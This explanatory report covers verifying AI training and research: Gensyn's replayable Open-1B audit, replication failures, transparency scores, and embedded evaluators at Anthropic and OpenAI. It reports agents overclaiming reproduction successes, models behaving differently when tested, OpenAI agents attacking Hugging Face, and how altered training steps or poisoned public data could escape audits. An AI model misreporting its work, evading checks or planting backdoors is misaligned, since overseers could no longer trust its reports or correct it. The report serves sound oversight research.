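Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn applied exact matching to a complete pretraining run. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps using 48 GPUs, and released it in September 2026. The arithmetic already gave the same results on different chips, but they still had to make it possible for one person with one computer to repeat what the 48 GPUs did together. The method has five parts.

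1. **A fixed data stream.** Ordinary training software deals out the text differently when the number of GPUs changes. Open-1B's text forms a single sequence of numbered windows, each 4,097 tokens long, and the order depends only on the list of files and one published seed. The GPUs take windows in turn. With 48 GPUs, window 60 goes to GPU 12 (counting from zero), and with 8 it goes to GPU 4, but it holds the same text and belongs to the same step.
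2. **A hash for every step.** A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. At each step the software hashes the text, the weights, the calculated changes and the running averages that the update rule relies on. Gensyn publishes the hashes.
3. **Saved checkpoints.** Gensyn released a checkpoint for every 100 steps. To check step 45,037, an auditor loads the checkpoint from step 45,000 and works forward.
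4. **Replay on one machine.** The auditor's computer does each GPU's share of a step in turn, then adds up the results in the same order as the cluster. If the hash matches the published one, the step is confirmed. This works on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.
5. **Many auditors.** The run took 27.8 days of computing on 48 GPUs, so a single GPU of the same type would need more than three and a half years. Different people therefore check different steps.

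The short gaps between Open-1B's checkpoints make this practical. For most of the run, the gap is under half a billion tokens. OpenEuroLLM also releases intermediate checkpoints for Prelude, but it saved one only every 2,400 steps, or about 20 billion tokens. Replaying a full stretch of 100 steps from Open-1B's run would still take one of the original GPUs about a day and a half, and a laptop far longer.

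There is some evidence that the method works. Engineering problems interrupted the training several times, and after each restart the team repeated some steps and compared the hashes with those from before the interruption. The team ran these checks on Gensyn's own cluster, though, and the paper does not report how many steps outsiders have checked. The paper also describes the arithmetic library as proprietary, so for now auditors are using Gensyn's software to test Gensyn's claim. The company has a commercial interest in the result. In December 2025 it began selling a digital token for a network in which people supply computing power for AI, and it advertises "deterministic verification" as a feature of the network.

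### What Open-1B gave up

The fivefold slowdown that Donaghy and colleagues report excludes hashing, which added about six seconds to each step. With hashing, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for ordinary software on the same machines, so the released run was nearly seven times slower. The team expects to remove most of the hashing delay by hashing on the GPUs.

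Open-1B also scores worse than OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size. It averages 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, and 50.1 against 61.5 on a separate set of ten tasks. Most of this gap probably comes from the amount of training, since OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens. The slowdown still contributed, since Donaghy and colleagues say they trained on so few tokens because of it and their limited resources.

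A better comparison is with a second model trained on the same text in the same order, using ordinary software and 16-bit arithmetic. By the end of training, the gap between the two models' prediction errors had grown to about 0.2 nats, so one model typically gives the correct next token about 22 percent more probability than the other. The likely cause is Open-1B's coarser 8-bit arithmetic.

### The chance of catching a change

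If auditors check only some of the steps, they may miss a dishonest one. Suppose a developer altered 10 steps out of 100,000, and auditors check 1,000 at random. Each altered step has a 99 percent chance of escaping. The chance that all ten escape is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90 percent, so the auditors catch at least one only about 10 percent of the time. If they check 30,000 steps, each altered step has a 70 percent chance of escaping, and the chance of catching at least one rises to about 97 percent. In general, if auditors check a fraction f of the steps and k steps were altered, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

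1 − (1 − f)^k

By this formula, a cheat who alters fewer steps is less likely to be caught. If only one step is altered, auditors who check 30 percent of the run have a 30 percent chance of finding it. Checking later steps won't reveal the change, because those steps start from the altered weights and replay perfectly. Each step in the main part of Open-1B's training covered 1,152 windows of text, enough to hold many planted examples, but one step changes the weights only slightly, which may not be enough to create a lasting backdoor.

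The calculation also assumes that auditors pick steps independently. They have to start from a checkpoint, so checking all 100 steps that follow it is more efficient. But if the ten altered steps all fall in the same stretch, checking ten random stretches out of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance of finding them, and checking 300 has a 30 percent chance. Volunteers would do better to divide up the entire run than to sample it. They would also need a way to tell whether the others had done their checks.

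### What a successful audit proves

The whole run produces a single hash, which commits Gensyn to one account of the training that others can then test. Donaghy and colleagues write that this hash "definitively proves" the model was trained as declared, but the hash alone doesn't prove this. If auditors confirm every step, they have shown that the published text, code and settings produced the published weights, with nothing added. Such an audit protects against backdoors that depend on secret data, which no ordinary release of files does.

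The audit lets an auditor be certain which documents the developer used, but it does not show that they are harmless. A developer could plant a backdoor in the public files and pass every check. Open-1B's data contains 332 million documents, far more than anyone could read, and even text that looks harmless can change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. Donaghy and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that the audit lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present.

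The audit also doesn't cover anything that happened before or after the run. If a developer had trained several models and published only the one that looked best, the audit would not reveal it. Open-1B has also had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. To audit something like Snowball, people would have to replay the training of every model in its chain of 14.

### Obstacles for the largest models

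The first obstacle is slower training. A fivefold slowdown would extend Olmo 3's 47 days of pretraining to nearly eight months. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the slowdown could be much smaller for a developer who uses only one type of chip, but auditors would then need the same type.

The problem of size is harder to avoid. Open-1B's training state takes about 10 bytes per weight, or 16 gigabytes per checkpoint and 13 terabytes for the full set. At the same rate, one checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would take 10 terabytes, and few volunteers have a machine that could replay a step from it. Hatta concedes that, at 2026 prices, it would not be meaningful to require most developers to make a trillion-weight model fully reproducible. He suggests starting with small, specialized models, letting outsiders rebuild only samples of a larger run, and having a neutral body publish the results.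 He also admits that strict rules could entrench the largest companies, which can best afford to comply.

Copyright is a problem even for developers who want to be open, because an auditor needs the exact text to replay a training step. Training only on material that is free to share, as the Apertus team tried to do, avoids part of this problem. But owners can later ask for their text to be removed. Open-1B's software joins documents end to end before cutting them into windows, so deleting one document shifts the text in the windows after it, and the hashes no longer match. A developer who honors a removal request after training can no longer offer the public a complete audit.

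Privacy raises the same conflict, with the added risk that the weights may reveal personal data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues filtered out personal information and trained with the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation to keep the model from memorizing whole passages. They report that the objective strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. This limits what people can extract from the model, but anyone who rebuilds the dataset for an audit still gets whatever personal details the filters missed. A company could instead let a few auditors replay training steps under a promise of confidentiality, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditors' result.

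## Repeating a published finding about an AI system

An audit like the one Gensyn designed for Open-1B can show that a training run happened as described. Researchers usually publish broader findings, such as that one training method beats another or that a chatbot can translate computer code. These findings can be wrong even if every computation behind them repeats exactly. The researchers may have had a lucky run, tested the model on questions that were in its training data, or worded the questions in a way that happened to suit the model.

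### Lucky and unlucky seeds

In reinforcement learning, the random seed affects both the model's starting weights and the actions it tries during training, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with very different performance. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained it ten times with the same algorithm and settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally be strong evidence that the groups came from different algorithms.

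There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so some divisions are likely to look lopsided. But a researcher who trains only five times sees only one of the two groups. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

A common rule of thumb for the number of runs needed is

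n ≈ 16 (σ/Δ)²

Here n is the number of runs for each method, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference between the methods. With n runs each, a researcher has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. Each method needs about 16 runs if the difference equals the standard deviation, and about 64 if it is half the standard deviation. Five runs each are enough only for differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more.

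Results also depend on the code. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of one algorithm on HalfCheetah with the same network shape, and the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A new method could therefore look like a large improvement only because its inventors compared it with a weak implementation of the old method.

According to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated more than 16 prominent deep reinforcement learning publications in 2021, some of them published six years earlier, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed.

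*GzDRL* (2026) describes a robot simulator that makes training fully repeatable, but results still depend on the random seed. The learning curves from five runs with the same seed coincided, while those from five runs with different seeds spread widely. Repeating one of those runs exactly would therefore give little idea of how well the algorithm usually works.

The problem is worse for large language models because training them is so expensive. At the cost reported for Olmo 3, five complete training runs would cost nearly $14 million, so researchers usually compare two full-size training recipes using one run of each. In smaller experiments, they can at least report every run. In the random-reward experiment on Olmo 3's predecessor, the best run gained far more than the average one, so reporting only the best result would have misled readers.

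### Test questions the model has already seen

Leakage happens when information from the test gets into training. The simplest case is a test question that also appears in the training data, but researchers can also cause it in less obvious ways, for example by filling in missing values using the training and test data together. The model then scores better on the test than it would on new cases. Rerunning the original code repeats the leak and gives the same inflated score, so it won't reveal the mistake.

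Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They also re-examined studies that predict civil wars, in which complicated machine learning models had appeared to beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

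Language models are especially prone to leakage because developers pretrain them on huge amounts of web text, which often include published tests. Such leakage is one explanation for Qwen's gains from random rewards. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data cannot rule leakage out. Test questions can also enter the training data when a researcher types them into the chatbot of a company that trains on its customers' conversations.

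### The wording of the question

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and punctuation, could shift one Llama model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. That was an extreme case, but a comparison of two models using a single prompt may partly measure which model the prompt happens to suit. Researchers can reduce this risk by trying several wordings and reporting the spread of results.

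A model's individual answers can change even when its average accuracy stays about the same. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a less common type of language model and found that settings with nearly the same accuracy could produce different answers to the same questions.

A prompt that works well on one version of a model may also work badly on the next. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, reran a study of a method that adds information about a piece of code to the prompt to help the model summarize it. They used a version of GPT-3.5 that was possibly newer than the one in the original study. The added information still slightly improved summaries of Java code, but it now made summaries of Python and PHP code worse.

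### Rerunning studies of commercial models

That study was one of 85 that Angermeir and colleagues examined. All 85 reported experiments with language models and came from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The team could get only five of the 18 to run. They repeated experiments from each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. They partly reproduced two of the five studies and failed to reproduce the other three.

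The largest gap was in a study of translating programs from one programming language to another, which reported that 79.9 percent of GPT-4's translations from Python succeeded. In 15 reruns, the team's 95 percent range was 45.6 to 55.3 percent. The results were much closer for a study of software for reading computer logs, where 25 of 32 published scores fell inside the range of the reruns.

Most of the failures had nothing to do with commercial models. Of the 85 articles, 35 came without code or data, and for another 15 the files were too incomplete to recover. Eight did not identify the model, using only a general term such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Among the 18 that had looked complete, six had missing files, six had problems with software versions, and five had ordinary programming errors. Another five relied on models that OpenAI had since retired, the only cause on the list that is specific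 to commercial models. (Some articles had several of these problems.)

The original results could still be correct despite the three failures. The translation study did not record which version of GPT-4 it used, so the team had to choose one. Another article named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but the team ran a later version. A rerun on a different version can show whether a finding lasts, but not whether the researchers reported it accurately. The team also chose not to ask the original researchers for help, to keep the test independent, though asking might have turned up some of the missing files.

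Official quality marks didn't help much either. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, gives a badge to papers whose code and data reviewers have judged reusable. About a year later, Angermeir and colleagues found that roughly half of the badged articles in their sample did not meet the requirements, because files were missing, the code didn't work or the instructions were inadequate.

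### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues have tried to work out which scientific claims a closed model can support. They identify three problems.

A company can change a model without changing its name, and when it retires the model, nobody can repeat the research that relied on it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether numbers are prime, on which scores changed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out at the time that the first version of this test contained only primes. A model that could never tell primes from composites would therefore appear to get worse if it switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite".

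Some companies let researchers request a dated version of a model, and OpenAI says it does not make changes that affect the outputs of such versions. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test that claim but couldn't, because too few of the studies had specified a dated version. According to Michaelov and colleagues, no company offers exact versions together with lasting access to old ones and credible assurances about both.

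The second problem is credit assignment. A chatbot includes more than a model. The company may add hidden instructions before the user's question, let the model search the web, or filter its output. If the chatbot does well at arithmetic, the reason may be that the model can use a calculator. An outsider who sees only the final answer can't separate the model's contribution from the rest, so they learn little about the model or how its developer trained it.

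The third is information restriction. Many experiments need the probabilities that a model assigns to different words, but closed models generally provide only text. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of a camper who forgets a pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher studying whether a model understands the physical world would want to know whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is its first choice. Asking the model which is more likely is a different test, because the answer also depends on how well the model handles questions about language. A model's stated confidence may also differ from the probabilities it calculates, which matters if a doctor wants to know how far to trust a diagnosis.

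Michaelov and colleagues conclude that different claims need different kinds of access:

| Claim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Some system can do a certain thing | Yes | Yes |
| This is a solution, and others can verify it | Yes | Yes |
| The model performs at a certain level | Only if its version stays fixed | Yes |
| One model performs better than another | Only if researchers can also separate the models from the products around them | Yes |
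| The model's outputs reveal why it behaves as it does | Only if the company solves all three problems | Yes |
| The model's internal workings explain its behavior | No | Sometimes, but this may also take the training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, and they don't consider better scores a sufficient reason to choose a closed one. That advice suits research on how language models work in general better than research on the most capable systems, since those are mostly closed and an open model may not behave the same way. They accept closed models for research on how products affect their users. They also note that a single demonstration of harmful behavior can matter in practice even if nobody knows how often the behavior occurs.

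A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions once has shown that it can, but a thousand harmless answers from last year's version are weak evidence of how this year's will behave. Once the company retires or changes the model, other people have to trust the researcher's record of what it wrote.

### When the answer can be checked by itself

A mathematical proof avoids this difficulty because the evidence is in the proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Outsiders had no access to the model, so they could not repeat the work that produced the manuscripts, but they could read the arguments. About 45 percent of the papers also came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's account in November. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts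 a day after releasing them because of a sign error.

The exception covers the proofs but not every claim about the model that wrote them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which implies at least some progress on roughly 9 percent of them. Checking that rate would require the full list of problems, the prompts and the model.

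### AI tools that check other people's work

Few researchers have time to rerun another study, but language models have made checking much less work. The largest effort so far is in economics, where several journals have long required authors to publish a replication package containing an article's code and data. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated workflow on 4,452 packages from five leading journals. It reran the calculations, compared them with the published results, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices.

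The workflow flagged something in the text or an appendix of 78 percent of the articles, but this doesn't mean that 78 percent reached a wrong conclusion. For 1,908 articles, the workflow also tested more directly whether the findings were solid, by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of them, removing a single unit of data changed a published estimate by more than 100 percent. The results are still provisional, and Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models.

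The reliability of such tools depends on how many errors they miss and how many false alarms they raise. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many errors models miss in papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent.

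The 99 percent figure applies to papers with a single error. Detection gets worse when a paper contains several, as a careless paper might. The figure also measures only recall, the share of real errors that a tool finds, so a tool that flagged every sentence would score perfectly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested false alarms separately, using an earlier model. They also found that the tools' confidence scores were too unreliable to use for deciding when a person could skip the review.

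Machine learning provides better evidence on false alarms. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers from a leading conference with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Eleven researchers judged 120 of these findings and rejected only 1.7 percent as incorrect, or 10 percent when trivial findings were included. Many of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between the method described in the paper and the one in the program, and others were serious mistakes in method.

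### Agents that repeat the experiments

Repeating an experiment is harder than reading code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repeat experiments from 100 papers from the same conference. Each agent received the paper, any materials its authors had released, and ample computing time. Before the test, the team chose one result from each paper for the agent to reproduce and decided how closely the agent had to match it.

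The best agent reproduced 41 percent of the results when the authors had released their code, data and trained weights. When the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model itself, the best rate was 27 percent. When the authors had released no code, it was 15 percent. Each group had only 33 or 34 papers, and each agent made one attempt at each paper, so the gap between 41 and 27 percent could be due to chance. The fall to 15 percent is more convincing because every agent did worst without code.

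Many of these failures probably reflect the agents' limits more than faults in the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite Edward Raff, who earlier reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64 percent, without using their original code. He worked with different papers, so the comparison is rough. But the agents also gave up early, using only 29 percent of the available computing time on average in their unsuccessful attempts. Their most common mistake was to write a new version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Without human reproductions for comparison, the team couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the seeds and hardware were responsible.

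Other agents may already do better than those Salunkhe and colleagues tested, since they left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Specialized training also seems to help. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reports that an agent with 27 billion weights, trained specifically to replicate papers, outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not practiced.

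An agent's own report is poor evidence that a reproduction succeeded. In Salunkhe and colleagues' test, one agent claimed 43 successful reproductions, but the separate model that graded the logs and outputs confirmed only 10. Another agent underreported, claiming 19 when the grader confirmed 27. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) therefore proposes a workflow in which the agent must save files supporting each result, and a job counts as finished only when those files pass a set of checks.

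Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organized a much larger reproduction effort, in which 1,221 participants used coding agents over 19 days to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026, another leading conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they fully reproduced 266 of the papers, or 12 percent. For 23 percent, at least one claim was contested or appeared to be false. The participants found some errors, including a flawed theorem and a program that did not calculate what its paper described. But some of the supposed refutations were wrong, and for 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* therefore treats the automatic leaderboard as a starting point, and staff read the logbooks before awarding prizes.

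### What still depends on the original researchers

An error can stay in the published record after someone finds it. Schaeffer and colleagues note that machine learning conferences, unlike journals, generally can't retract a paper or attach a correction without its authors' cooperation. They describe a researcher who discovered that a widely noticed new training method had looked good only because its inventors had badly tuned the standard method they compared it with. The researcher mentioned this on Twitter but never wrote it up, believing the field wouldn't value a publication about it. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a separate track for refutations. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, now has something close to that. Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for an official reproducibility track there in December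 2026, few compared with the hundreds of discrepancies that one AI tool found in 100 papers.

The tools also need the researchers' files. The economics project was possible because journals had spent years requiring authors to hand theirs over. In machine learning, Iversen and colleagues found code for 87 of their 100 papers, but there were only 8 for which their agent could locate the code behind every result it tried to trace. Where code is missing, an agent has to guess at the details the paper leaves out, and if it then gets a different number, it is hard to tell whose mistake it was.

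Rerunning the code from a complete package is still a limited check, because it will reproduce the published numbers even if the researchers invented their data or measured the wrong thing. Testing for those problems requires data from another source. Schwartz and colleagues cite a project by Muravyev (2026) that did this in finance, rebuilding the main results of 1,328 articles from the underlying databases and re-estimating 1,005 of them with data from later years.

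Experiments on a closed model may be impossible to repeat once the model is retired. Most of the code-summary study that Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun used OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model. An agent could probably repair the study's outdated software and write any missing scripts, but it could not repeat the experiments that used this model unless OpenAI made it available again.

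## What companies disclose, and what reviewers inside them can check

People who study a closed model depend on what its developer chooses to tell them. Since 2023, a group of university researchers has scored the major developers on how much they disclose, and the latest scores are low. Laws in Europe and California now require some disclosure. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access inside the company, see material that the public can't. These reviewers can check much more than other outsiders, but everyone else has to trust part of their work without being able to check it.

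### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 one-point indicators about their most important foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as the one behind a chatbot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) groups the indicators by whether they concern the resources that went into a model, the model itself, or what happens after its release. The 34 indicators on resources include 12 on how the company acquired its data and 9 on computing.

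The team asks each company for a report on its practices. If a company doesn't send one, the team compiles one from public information. The team then decides whether each disclosure is detailed enough to earn the point, and companies can clarify their answers.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes an indicator about web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. OpenAI earned the point by naming its crawler, GPTBot, and explaining that website owners can keep it out by changing their robots.txt file or blocking a published list of internet addresses. Other indicators are broader, including one in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* on how the developer gets training data. It lists six methods, from crawling the web to generating text with other models, and the developer is asked to say which of these or any other methods it uses.

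The index measures what companies disclose, not how they behave, so a company could earn a point by clearly describing a bad practice. The researchers also work from documents, so they usually have no direct way to confirm that a disclosure is true.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The third edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published on December 9, 2025, covers 13 companies. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The project's website presents it as the latest edition, though some later articles misdate it to 2026.

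IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, came next. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Most of the best-known developers were in the middle, where Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

Some companies became less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing the computing, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had reported a year earlier.

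But the two averages are based on different indicators and different sets of companies. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. Of the companies it contacted, 30 percent agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent. Much of the improvement in 2024 had come from new information in these reports, so a company that doesn't submit one is likely to lose points.

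The team also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for about half of the 17-point fall. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that disclosure is low than that it is declining at any particular rate.

Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing used for training, how people use the models, and the models' effects on society. Ten companies disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and design.

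Developers that release their models' weights are not always transparent about other things. On average, they scored higher on transparency than other developers, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all finished in the bottom half. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give auditors and other outside bodies access to the data.

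No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so readers can't rule out that the training data included test questions. This is the most serious gap for anyone trying to repeat a finding. Companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training and to give technical information to businesses that build products on the models. They must also keep more detailed documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to that office.

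California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, along with a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Neither law requires developers to publish the training data itself or enough detail to rebuild a model.

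At the federal level, American companies disclose information mainly to the government. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that an executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The framework is secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about it and sued to get them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government responded with 132 pages, which revealed very little.

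### Why reviewers want to be inside

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final checkpoint of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone won't reveal those. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

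Apollo cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It says that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same level of access as employees.

The heads of both companies promised something close to that in September. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, with the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access".

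### The terms at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

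METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how Anthropic's models are designed. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. The working conditions are similar, but a bank examiner works for a government agency that can legally demand records, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture, get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

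### The terms at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations, each with a specific assignment. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

| Reviewer | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six people with employee-like access; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
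| METR at OpenAI | Harmful or unintended behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; limits on using what employees tell them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside the company |
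| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some of them |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's access is not "employee-level". OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce can read the models' raw reasoning and many records from earlier training and tests. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, and it will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

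The most serious restriction is that Transluce can publish results only about models OpenAI has released, although it will examine at least one unreleased model. Apollo argued for putting evaluators inside companies mainly because danger can arise before release, and the public will learn least from Transluce about that period. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see them.

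Apollo may publish more, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee's offhand remark may be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI a chance to keep an accurate remark out of the report. Apollo's main protection is that it can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

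Critics object most to the limits on reviewers' conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, where staff discuss their work.

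OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

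Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI created it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't fulfill Altman's promise. The published terms support that conclusion. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assignment resembles contract work more than an independent assessment, because the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### Turning access into evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes a problem that better terms of access would not solve. An evaluator with full access may still not understand what they see, or may understand it but be unable to demonstrate it to anyone else.

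Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. By that standard, Anthropic's terms are much better than OpenAI's, because METR's team can ask any colleague what a document means.

Chiodo worries about the same closeness. Auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays may find it hard to criticize people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The risk is real, but limiting conversations is a poor remedy because the evaluators then lose the information they came for. It might be better to rotate the evaluators, or to have a second team review their conclusions from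 outside.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject because it is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

There is some evidence that reviewers with privileged access will disagree with a company in public. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, or a less capable one, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

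METR was judging Anthropic's argument, so its verdict doesn't mean that the risk was high. The verdict is still a more useful check than a general assurance that outsiders have reviewed the report, because readers can look up the argument and see whether METR's objections are fair. However, they can't examine the unpublished material that METR also used.

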